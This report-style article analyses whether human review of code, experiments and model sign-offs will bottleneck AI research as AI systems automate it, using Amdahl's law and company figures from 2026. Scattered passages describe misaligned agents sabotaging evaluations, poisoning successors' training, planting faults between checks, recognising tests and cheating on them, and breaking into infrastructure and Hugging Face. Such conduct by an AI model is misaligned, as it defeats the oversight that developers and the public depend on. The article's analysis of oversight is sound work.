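# Human review as a bottleneck in accelerating AI research

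## The AI research loop and where people check it

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. For most of the field's history, people drove every step. At the leading companies, AI systems now write most of the code, run many of the experiments and help test their own successors, while people choose the goals and check the results. In this research loop, people and AI systems design, train, test and approve a new AI system, which then helps develop the next one. Each pass through the loop produces one generation, and the calendar time it takes is the cycle time.

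Much of the loop now runs at the speed of computers, but some steps still depend on a person to read a code change, make sense of an experiment or decide whether a model is safe to use. A human-paced check is any review, evaluation or approval whose duration depends on how fast people read, think and decide. These checks keep faults out of the next generation of models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself*, an account of its own work, that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

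### One generation from start to finish

A generation starts with researchers deciding which problems to work on and which experiments should get scarce computing power. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, according to the company's September report *Research acceleration* (2026). Only a minimal fraction of the output of its coding agents (AI systems that write and run code to carry out long tasks by themselves) went to high-level planning. The check at this stage is a researcher's judgement that a question is worth asking, which weeds out dead ends and can also stop a harmful agenda. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, steering a company towards the kinds of model that people would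 find hardest to monitor.

The next step is writing code for the experiment, the data and the systems that run both. In code review, a second engineer traditionally reads each proposed change before it enters the shared codebase, looking for bugs, security holes and, in the worst case, backdoors (hidden flaws that someone can exploit later). At Anthropic, an AI reviewer (an AI system that checks the work or conduct of other AI systems) now reads proposed changes before they can merge.

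Researchers then run experiments, usually small ones, to find out whether an idea helps, and people check whether the gain is real and will hold at full scale. A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows why a good score is not enough evidence. Claude agents worked on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one reliably. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a team that had looked only at the 97% could have built the method into its next model expecting a gain it might not get.

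Ideas that survive go into a large training run. People have to approve the expense before the run starts, then monitor the run for technical faults and signs that the model is learning unsafe behaviour. Agents have begun to do much of this monitoring. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported OpenAI's November results, in which agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

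The agents also need monitoring while they work. Anthropic had about 30,000 of them doing research and engineering at any one moment in August 2026. AI reviewers scan the records of what agents do and flag suspicious cases, and people read a tiny selection of the flags. This monitoring is meant to catch agents that sabotage research, get around restrictions or break into systems. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident disclosed by OpenAI in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reading three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it, so most of the delay came after human review had begun.

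Once a model exists, safety evaluations test it for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and for misaligned behaviour. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model into more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules. Evaluations are meant to produce such findings, but interpreting their results is harder than running them. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, and standard evaluations have recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

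The go/no-go decisions come next. A sign-off is a person's formal approval, without which a step may not proceed. A new model needs at least two sign-offs, one for use inside the company and one for public release. Public release gets most of the attention, but internal use matters more for the research loop because, once approved, the model can help build its successor, with access much like an employee's. Both sign-offs are meant to stop a model whose evaluations look bad or whose safeguards are too weak for what it can do. Senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees make these decisions.

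Outside assessment adds a check on the company's own judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined a report that Anthropic had issued in August. METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An insider with a stake in the answer could easily miss or play this down. The review was published on November 5, almost four months after the date it covered. It also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. For the companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative.

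### Work, review and decision

People can do three things at any of these stages, and AI is taking them over at different speeds. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research call them work, review and decision. Work means carrying out the research, which includes writing code, preparing training data and supplying the reward signals from which a model learns. Review means monitoring agents for harmful conduct and checking the quality of their plans and output. Decision covers both setting direction, by choosing the questions and experiments, and authorisation. Authorisation means approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if the choice were wrong, such as starting a costly training run, deploying a model or loosening the oversight of agents.

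Public evidence suggests that companies have handed most of the research work to AI agents. They are quickly handing over review too, and people at OpenAI and Anthropic read well under 0.01% of what the agents do. Companies have handed over decisions least, though there are early signs of change. In the April project on weak supervisors, the agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful part left to people was setting the direction.

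Automating AI research can make human oversight of it better or worse. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, and the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can narrow this gap because researchers who no longer write code have more time for review, agents leave fuller records than human colleagues do, and better AI systems may make fewer errors. It can also widen the gap, because automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions per week to review, and people who no longer do the work themselves may lose the close knowledge they need to spot mistakes. If each generation of AI is a bigger jump than the last, each decision also carries higher stakes. Chan and colleagues do not claim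 to know which effect is larger, and they propose their measurements largely because the data to settle the question do not exist.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, provides the most widely used measure of automation in AI research. O*NET is a database that economists use to describe the tasks in American jobs. The paper breaks the job of an AI researcher into more than sixty tasks, in six groups: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Later authors write these ratings as automation levels, AL0 to AL5.

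| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The same work in the same way |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the calls and stitch the pieces together |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
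| AL5, autonomous | The task from end to end | Little or nothing |

As the right-hand column shows, a person still does part of the task at AL3, but at AL4 their remaining work is almost entirely reviewing and deciding. A company whose tasks move from AL3 to AL4 is therefore turning its researchers into checkers, whether or not it intends to.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, shows this shift in the company's own tasks. In August AI led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or higher. The company's own models supplied the ratings. Epoch AI concedes that the scale is quite subjective even when people do the rating, and the difference between collaborating and leading is small. If many tasks were just below leading in February,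 a modest improvement could have moved them all into the higher category at once. The direction of change is hard to doubt, but the exact figure of 26% is less reliable.

OpenAI uses a simpler measure, the hours that agents run. Until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. OpenAI found that agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday by mid-August and 5.7 by November. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 workdays means 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, summed over many agents running at once, including those that other agents launch. The figure does not mean that one AI system did three days of research in a day. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ratio, with interactive agents by August running for six times as many hours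 as employees worked. The two companies count different agents and different staff, so the ratios are not directly comparable.

None of these figures measures progress. An agent that spends a night on an approach that fails adds as much to the runtime total as one that finds a breakthrough. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI's follow-up in November, rightly lists agent usage under "inputs". Code volume is an output, but it is a poor measure of progress. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic also thought somewhat high. Pistillo and colleagues cite a more direct measure of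 progress, METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. The three numbers have different baselines, so the ratios between them aren't meaningful, but the numbers get smaller as the measure gets closer to improvement in the models.

A new model depends on many steps, and OpenAI points out that a failure at any one of them can hold up the rest. Extra code is of little use while it waits for computing power or for a person. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. In the November results that Udinmwen covered, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.

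### The careful lineage and its rival

Companies have reason to check every generation of models, not only those they plan to sell, because one model can pass a fault to the next. A misaligned model working inside the loop could tamper with its successor's training or sabotage the evaluations that would have exposed the fault. The successor would then have the same fault and greater ability. Pistillo and colleagues call this a misalignment cycle. It remains a projection, though they note that misaligned agents have already tried to hack outside organisations.

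A careful lineage is a succession of AI generations in which each one is checked, and corrected if necessary, before it builds the next. A less careful rival might run the same evaluations but put the new model to work before the results are in, or let reviewers approve changes they don't understand. Either way it saves time on every generation, but it loses some of that time dealing with faults it missed. For example, in July 2026, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service that its training depended on. It also paused reinforcement learning, a main stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

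AI could speed up the machine-run steps equally for two developers, one that checks each generation of models and one that does not. If the checks take as many days as before, they fill a growing share of a shrinking cycle (an instance of Amdahl's law), and the developer that skips them pulls away faster with each generation. If the checks speed up as much as the other steps, they take the same share of the cycle as before. Companies have reason to worry about the difference, because some of them expect an early advantage to compound once models help build their successors. The question is therefore whether checks can keep pace with the rest of the loop.

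## Why a fixed human delay takes a growing share of each cycle

Suppose one generation takes w days of work that AI can speed up, followed by h days of human-paced checks. The checks take up h/(w + h) of the cycle. As w shrinks and h stays the same, that share approaches 100%.

Suppose a careful developer needs 90 days of work and 10 days of checks for its first generation of model. Each new model then makes the work three times faster, but the checks still take 10 days. A rival gets the same speed-up and skips the checks.

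| Generation | Work (days) | Checks (days) | Careful developer's cycle (days) | Human share | Careful cycle as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 1.11 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 25% | 1.33 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 10 | 13.3 | 75% | 4 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 10 | 11.1 | 90% | 10 |

The last column is (w + h)/w. In the first generation the careful developer takes 11% longer than its rival, which it could plausibly make up for with better ideas or more computing power. By the fifth it takes ten times as long, because its checks still take ten days while the rival's cycle has shrunk from three months to just over a day. The rival finishes its fifth generation on day 134, when the careful developer is still checking its second.

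### Amdahl's law

The general rule comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967) argued against the trend toward machines built from many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were for managing data, and this work seemed to have to run in sequence. A special-purpose machine might halve it, but a fifth of the original work would still run at the old speed. The whole job could therefore run only about five times faster, or seven on generous assumptions, however many processors shared the rest. Amdahl concluded that effort put into parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed rises by nearly as much.

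The 1967 paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the rule as a formula. If a fraction s of the original time cannot speed up, and the remaining fraction p runs N times faster, then

speed-up = 1/(s + p/N)

As N grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/s, where s is the human share of the cycle at the start. In the example, s is 10%, so the maximum speed-up is tenfold. The careful developer's cycle becomes 2.5, 5, 7.5 and then 9 times shorter than the original. Even infinitely fast AI would only shorten it to 10 days.

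A developer in a hurry will look for savings first in the work and later in the checks. In the first generation, tripling the speed of the work saves 60 days and halving the time spent on checks saves five. By the fifth, tripling the speed saves less than a day, while halving the checking time still saves five days out of eleven. Pistillo and colleagues argue that each further step a company hands to AI brings a larger speed-up than the last, so holding back puts it at a growing commercial disadvantage. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

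Forecasters disagree about how far Amdahl's law applies to AI research. In the forecast *AI 2027*, automated researchers eventually speed up progress by factors of 250 and then 2,000. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that such factors require almost every part of the work to accelerate. If AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload, and AI gives little help with ten of them, those ten make up at least 1% of the work and cap the overall speed-up at 100.

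Commenters on the essay replied that the forecast assumes AI systems that are better than the best human researchers at every relevant activity, and many times faster. They argued that no slow activities would then remain, so any limit would have to come from computing power. This is right about activities that are slow because AI is bad at them, but it doesn't address sign-offs that a developer reserves for a person. Those take as long as the person takes, however capable the AI becomes. More capable AI can shorten them only if the developer stops requiring a person.

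### What the argument assumes

The example assumes that the checks don't get faster, that every generation needs them, and that the other steps keep speeding up. It also assumes that the checks lie on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the cycle time, so shortening a step outside that chain saves no time.

Outside testers may already be getting less time to check models. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of public disclosures, shows that METR spent three weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. In early 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. These figures don't prove a trend, since companies often don't disclose testing time and METR had only about a week with some models in early 2025. But testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026)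 also said they were getting days where they used to get weeks.

Shorter access doesn't mean that testers now finish the same check sooner. Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Stopping a check before the testers have an answer saves time much as skipping it would. The h in the formula has to be the time a proper check takes, which companies can't reduce by setting an earlier deadline.

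A check lengthens the research cycle only if research has to wait for it. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported on a US arrangement under which developers could give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems. Thirty days is longer than the entire third cycle in the example, but a wait before public launch need not delay research, because the company can use the model internally in the meantime. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises safety policies built around pre-release testing for this reason. Such testing suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the customer, but an AI model can do harm inside the company that built it. Therefore h should include only the checks a model must pass before it starts work on its successor. A developer that tests just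 before release would see little growth in the share of each cycle spent on review, but its tests would not protect against harm from earlier internal use.

The most doubtful premise is that everything else speeds up. If each generation also needed a 20-day training run that AI could not shorten, the fixed part of the cycle would be 30 days and the human share could never exceed one third. Some experiments do have such a floor. *Auto-RecSys* (2026), which describes agents that run experiments on recommender systems, notes that an industry-scale training run still takes days no matter who launches it. Taken literally, the example also implies that the rival would complete infinitely many generations within 135 days, which is impossible. Something other than people must eventually set a limit, but the argument needs only that the work gets much faster than the checks before that happens.

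### Three ways check time can grow

Holding h at 10 days is a simplification too. Some checks take a set time per generation, some take longer when there is more output to inspect, and some take longer because a more capable model is harder to judge. These differences determine whether hiring more reviewers would help.

Waiting periods and committee decisions take a roughly fixed time. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. That is at least four calendar weeks, however long the model took to build. Adding people doesn't shorten a waiting period and rarely makes a committee decide faster.

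The work of reviewing code grows with the amount of code. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) builds this into a model in the style of Amdahl's law. It divides a task into small decisions and assumes that people must inspect at least some fraction of the results, so human effort rises in proportion to the size of the task. In Liang's simulations, a more accurate agent that also caught most of its own errors cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but doubling the task still doubled the effort. The simulations illustrate the model's assumptions but are not evidence for them. Liang says the assumptions would fail if automated tests or formal proofs could establish whether the output is correct, because verification would then no longer have to grow with the volume of output.

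Judging by Liang's arithmetic on errors, reviewers could also keep up if errors became rarer as fast as output grew. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch at 80% or more, people must check its work every 22 steps. At 99.9% per step, they need to check only every 223. This works for accidental errors, which occur at random, but an agent that plants a fault deliberately can place it between two checks.

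In the example, AI does the same work in fewer days, so the amount to review in each generation stays constant, and so does the time needed to check it. Review time grows if the developer uses some of its new speed to do more. Suppose output per generation doubles each time while the work still gets three times faster. The work then takes 90, 60, 40, 27 and 18 days, and the same reviewers need 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 days to check it. The human share rises from 10% to 90%, exactly as before, but the cycle time falls only from 100 days to 80 before the extra output raises it to 178.

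Money can most easily shorten this kind of check, because code review divides well among people. Sixteen times as many reviewers would bring the fifth generation's checks back to ten days. A company that cannot expand its review capacity (the amount of work reviewers can properly check in a given time) will be tempted to review less. The company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) did so, letting much of its code bypass substantive human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) predicts that the volume of AI output will threaten human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts could not understand.

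Review is also becoming more difficult, and hiring helps least with this problem. Models now cheat on tests more often, and evaluators have to work out how a model that recognises a test would behave if there were no sign that it was being observed. Tests also stop being informative once every model scores highly on them. Axios reports that clients of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark. Building it responsibly would have meant competing with hostile governments to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Chan and colleagues raise the possibility that automated research will produce results in unfamiliar mathematics that human reviewers would struggle to follow.

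If increasing difficulty made each check in the example take 50% longer than the one before, the fifth would take 51 days. The cycle time would fall to 32.5 days in the third generation, then rise to 52 by the fifth, when human checks would account for 98% of it. The growth rate is made up, because nobody has published a measurement of how the check time h changes with capability, but any steady growth in h eventually makes cycles longer, however fast the work becomes. The fixed delay in the main example is therefore a fairly optimistic assumption.

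### Checking one generation while building the next

A developer could avoid the wait by starting on the next generation as soon as the new model exists and checking that model in the meantime. Factories and software teams often overlap their work this way. The cycle time is then the larger of w and h rather than their sum.

In the example, this overlap gives cycles of 90, 30, 10, 10 and 10 days. The checks add no time for the first three generations, so the careful developer keeps pace with its rival. After that, h exceeds w and the checks delay the developer again, making the rival three times as fast in the fourth generation and nine times as fast in the fifth. Overlapping two steps can at most halve the cycle, which happens when they take equally long. By the fifth generation, it saves 1.1 days out of 11.1.

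If each check still takes ten days, the developer can go faster only by running several generations at once, so that checks no longer delay the next generation. Matching the rival's pace in the fifth generation means starting a new model every 1.1 days, which leaves about nine unchecked generations under way at any moment. If each check occupies a team of reviewers full time, the developer also needs nine teams.

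For ordinary faults, building on a model before its check is finished saves time unless almost every generation fails, though it may waste a lot of computing power. When a check finds a bug, the developer discards the models built on the faulty one and loses about ten days. Waiting for the checks adds ten days to every generation, whether or not there is a bug. The case against running far ahead of the checks therefore has to rest on harm that discarding the models would not undo, rather than on lost time.

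Reviewing each model before it helps build the next is meant to prevent harm that deleting models later cannot undo. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could sabotage evaluations, subvert alignment research, or poison the data and reward models that train its successor. If the verdict on a model arrives after it has nine unchecked descendants, it may already have done all of these. Deleting the descendants would not remove a backdoor from the code that every later model relies on, or undo a break-in at another company. If the model has tampered with its own evaluation, the review may not produce a bad verdict, and then nobody will delete anything.

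Models can do damage even while they are being checked. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing. Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks a capable misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal evaluation. It still matters whether the check comes before the model starts building its successor, because a model under test can be kept in a restricted environment, while a model building its successor needs access to the code, the data and the computing power. Overlapping the generations gives nine models in a row that access before anyone knows whether the first is safe enough to have it.

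The developer can overlap review and research more safely by letting the last model that passed its checks continue the research while people examine the newest one. This keeps the computers busy without letting an unchecked model build anything, but improvements in the newest model can't speed up research until its check is over.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows mathematically why that catch matters. The model in the paper has a quantity R, which compares how strongly a gain in AI's research ability feeds back into further research with how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. It also has a delay, τ, between an improvement and its return as faster research. As research throughput rises, the rate at which gains amplify approaches

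ln(R)/τ

which means that a gain multiplies by R once per delay and no faster. More computing power or more agents cannot raise this limit unless τ gets shorter. If τ includes a ten-day check, gains multiply by R at most once every ten days. The delay has no effect on whether R is above 1, however. Human checks of fixed length would slow a self-amplifying process without stopping it.

### One check for several generations

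A developer might instead check only some generations. To hold the human share at 10% in the example, it would have to check one generation in three at the second generation's pace, one in nine at the third's, and one in 81 at the fifth's. Skipping checks makes sense when successive models barely differ, as when a company slightly retrains a model that has already passed, but much less sense when each model triples the speed of research. It also lets unchecked models build their successors, as running nine generations at once does.

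Gustafson objected to Amdahl's law on the grounds that people with a faster computer usually take on a bigger problem rather than solving the same one sooner. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, a machine with 1,024 processors achieved speed-ups of over 1,000 on three scientific programs. Amdahl's formula would have allowed speed-ups of only about 110 to 200, because 0.4% to 0.8% of the work had to be done in sequence.

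A developer could likewise keep spending 90 days of work on each generation but fit more research into them, reaching 81 times as much by the fifth. The human share of each cycle would stay at 10%, and a checked model would do all the building. But the developer could put its gains back into research only once every 100 days, while the rival could do so almost daily. The ten days of checks would also have to cover 81 times as much research. Gustafson's speed-ups depended on the sequential part of the job staying the same size as the problem grew. That condition would fail if checks took longer as the research grew in volume or difficulty.

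## Whether human checks or computing power set the pace

Training runs and large experiments take days or months of computing. If a run takes much longer than the reviews around it, faster reviewers would barely shorten the time it takes to develop a generation of models. On this view, computing power is the real limit on AI research, and most review happens while runs are in progress.

Whether a review can overlap with a run depends on when its result is needed. While one experiment trains, a researcher can read the code for the next one without adding calendar time. But a person who must approve the code for a run has to do so before it starts, and nobody can judge the final results until it ends. Those two checks normally add time to the cycle however long the computing takes, though they are a smaller share of the total when the run is long.

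A queue for computing power can also hide the delay from the first of these checks. If agents have proposed more experiments than the company's machines can run, a newly approved experiment would have to wait for chips anyway. Spending a day reviewing it then causes no extra delay, as long as other approved experiments are ready to run.

### Experiments that take days whoever launches them

At Meta, where *Auto-RecSys* agents run experiments on recommender systems, one research cycle often takes three to seven days, including coming up with an idea, writing the code, training the model, recovering from failures and analysing the result. Without the agents, each idea takes hours to days of hands-on work. This falls to minutes when people check only the choice of idea and the code, and agents do the rest. Meta's researchers chose not to measure the system by total cycle time, because most of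 that time is training, which the agents don't speed up.

This is fairly direct evidence for the computing view. If the two checks took half an hour together and training took three days, removing the checks would shorten the experiment by less than 1%. But the "minutes" are the time people spend working, which can be far less than the time an experiment waits for them. An agent that finishes its code at six in the evening may wait until nine the next morning for a ten-minute review. That 15-hour wait is about a fifth as long as a three-day training run.

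Meta gets around the slow training by testing many ideas at once. A team can now handle more than a dozen ideas with the attention that one used to need, so it can finish several experiments a week although each still takes days. Computing power determines how soon each result arrives, but the team may get fewer results if people don't have time to check them all. At half an hour of checks per idea, a dozen ideas need six hours of review. Three dozen would need more than two working days, even if each training run took no longer.

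The system can also run without these checks. Meta's researchers prefer to run it this way only for low-risk ideas on models already familiar to the system, because unchecked agents might use training runs on weaker ideas. When computing power is scarce, a few minutes of reading can save days of machine time, so some human checks speed research up.

Other human work is easier to remove. The researchers followed 31 rounds of experiments on one model and counted the steps agents spent recovering from operational failures, such as wrong hardware settings or mismatched software versions. The system records each error and its fix. Recovery steps fell from 4.0 to 1.3 per round, jumped when the underlying setup changed, and then fell to 0.5 over the last six rounds. The sample is only one model, but the result suggests agents can learn to handle crashed jobs that would once have waited for an engineer.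 Deciding whether an idea deserves a training run is a different kind of work, and so are the safety evaluations and sign-offs a developer needs after training a new frontier model.

### Limits on running research in parallel

Running more experiments in parallel helps only up to a point. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard models of automated research leave out this limit. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery, because a second copy of an idea is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can do different useful tasks at the same time and then combine the results.

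Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever makes this possible, such as software that coordinates teams of agents. The argument can be written as

effective research input = min(raw input, input that can work in parallel)

Raw input includes researchers, whether human or AI, and computing power. Once progress is limited by the capacity to coordinate that input, a million more agents add nothing until coordination improves.

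Part of the limit comes from what Trammell calls the serial depth of experiments, meaning that some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes a technical advance such as faster chips. The rest comes from coordinating agents, which have to plan work that doesn't overlap, learn from each other's results and fit the findings together. Agents should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share complete records, but Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain rather than remove the limit.

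Whether AI progress accelerates depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with research inputs, progress can accelerate as the standard models predict. If it improves more slowly than inputs but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation might raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which case applies. One possible test is to give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem and record when the extra agents start duplicating work.

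All of this would apply to a laboratory with no people in it, which supports the view that removing human checks would still leave a minimum cycle time. But serial depth can also make human delays worse, because when each experiment depends on the last and a person has to interpret each result before the next one can start, the delay recurs in every round. A discovery that takes four rounds, each with a day of review, would include four days of review.

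| Computing per round | Review per round | Time for four rounds | Share spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 1 day | 84 days | 5% |
| 5 days | 1 day | 24 days | 17% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 8 days | 50% |
| 1 hour | 1 day | 4.2 days | 96% |

The view that computing power sets the pace is right for the top row of the table but wrong for the bottom one. Faster chips or smaller experiments would move a developer down the table. More chips of the same speed would do so only if the developer could split each experiment among them.

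### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The debate over whether the forecast *AI 2027* ignores Amdahl's law also became a debate about computing power. The forecasters had anticipated the objection and argued that even if running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up at all, an AI that chose much better experiments could still more than double the rate of progress, because each experiment would be worth more. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* replies that AI research has many more than two parts, including collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and that choosing better experiments cannot make up for delays in all of them.

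One commenter answered by imagining a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster than a person and working on pure mathematics, which needs almost no computing. Mathematics involves many activities too, but the copies could do everything the originals could, so the commenter expected progress to be more than 1,000 times faster. AI research differs because it needs experiments. The commenter therefore said that anyone who doubts the very large speed-ups should argue from limits on computing and show that better research can't overcome them.

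The essay's author partly conceded, because the objection had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of how much the forecast's AI researchers could do. But the author still expected AI to remain poor at some activities for a while. If it chose experiments badly, many fast copies of it would be of little use, and people would have to keep choosing the experiments. The disagreement was now about how long it would take to build an AI without such weaknesses.

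The commenter also doubted that computing power would be a firm limit. They guessed that the median employee of an AI company is probably ten times worse at using it than the best one, so an AI far better than the best might get 100 times as much from the same chips. These guesses extrapolate well beyond human ability. If they are right, human checks matter more, because a developer that needs a hundredth of the computing power for the same result would spend less time waiting for machines but just as long waiting for a required sign-off.

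### What the companies' figures show about pace

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

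Much of the published case rests on an index of benchmark scores. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

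Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. This counts against the simplest computing view, in which progress can go only as fast as the supply of chips allows. Computing power could still be a limit, since AI may have helped researchers get more out of each chip. The evidence is also hard to reconcile with the idea that human checks already hold progress to its old pace.

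METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take much of this on trust because, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted parts therefore probably include the best evidence of whether people or chips are closer to limiting Anthropic.

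The gap between code output and research progress is weaker evidence. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did in earlier years. Kwa (2026), giving a personal view that others at METR dispute, estimates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Something else may be holding back part of the gain. Amdahl's formula gives a rough illustration. If coding became eight times faster, nothing else changed and overall progress doubled, about 43% of the original work would still be running at its old speed. The calculation doesn't show whether that 43% is people thinking or computers training models.

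Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true if the effect was recent or too small to show up in the index. The October figures are compatible with either human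 review or computing power limiting the pace, since people were involved in most code changes and more computing did help.

OpenAI expects both limits to matter. In September it predicted that the tasks AI is worst at would take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and that computing power might matter more as other bottlenecks eased. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone. Agents do seem to have reduced researchers' need for help from colleagues. Several teams that held office hours to help with failing experiments saw attendance drop, and one stopped holding them.

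Agents need computing power too. By mid-August, OpenAI researchers in the top tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 worth a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day in November. Chips that run agents cannot run experiments at the same time, so replacing human work with agents can make computing power the tighter limit.

OpenAI's November report includes data on how researchers divide their time among the inputs to research, which can show which tasks still need people. In Udinmwen's account of the same release, agents did well at checking training runs and badly at complex inference code, which suggests that the need for people varies a lot by task. But hours of work do not measure delay. A researcher could spend 30 hours a week reading results while the next run trains and hold nothing up, whereas a manager's ten-minute approval could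 come three days after a run was ready. To find the bottleneck, a company would have to record when each step could have started and when it did.

### Why idle sessions do not measure delay

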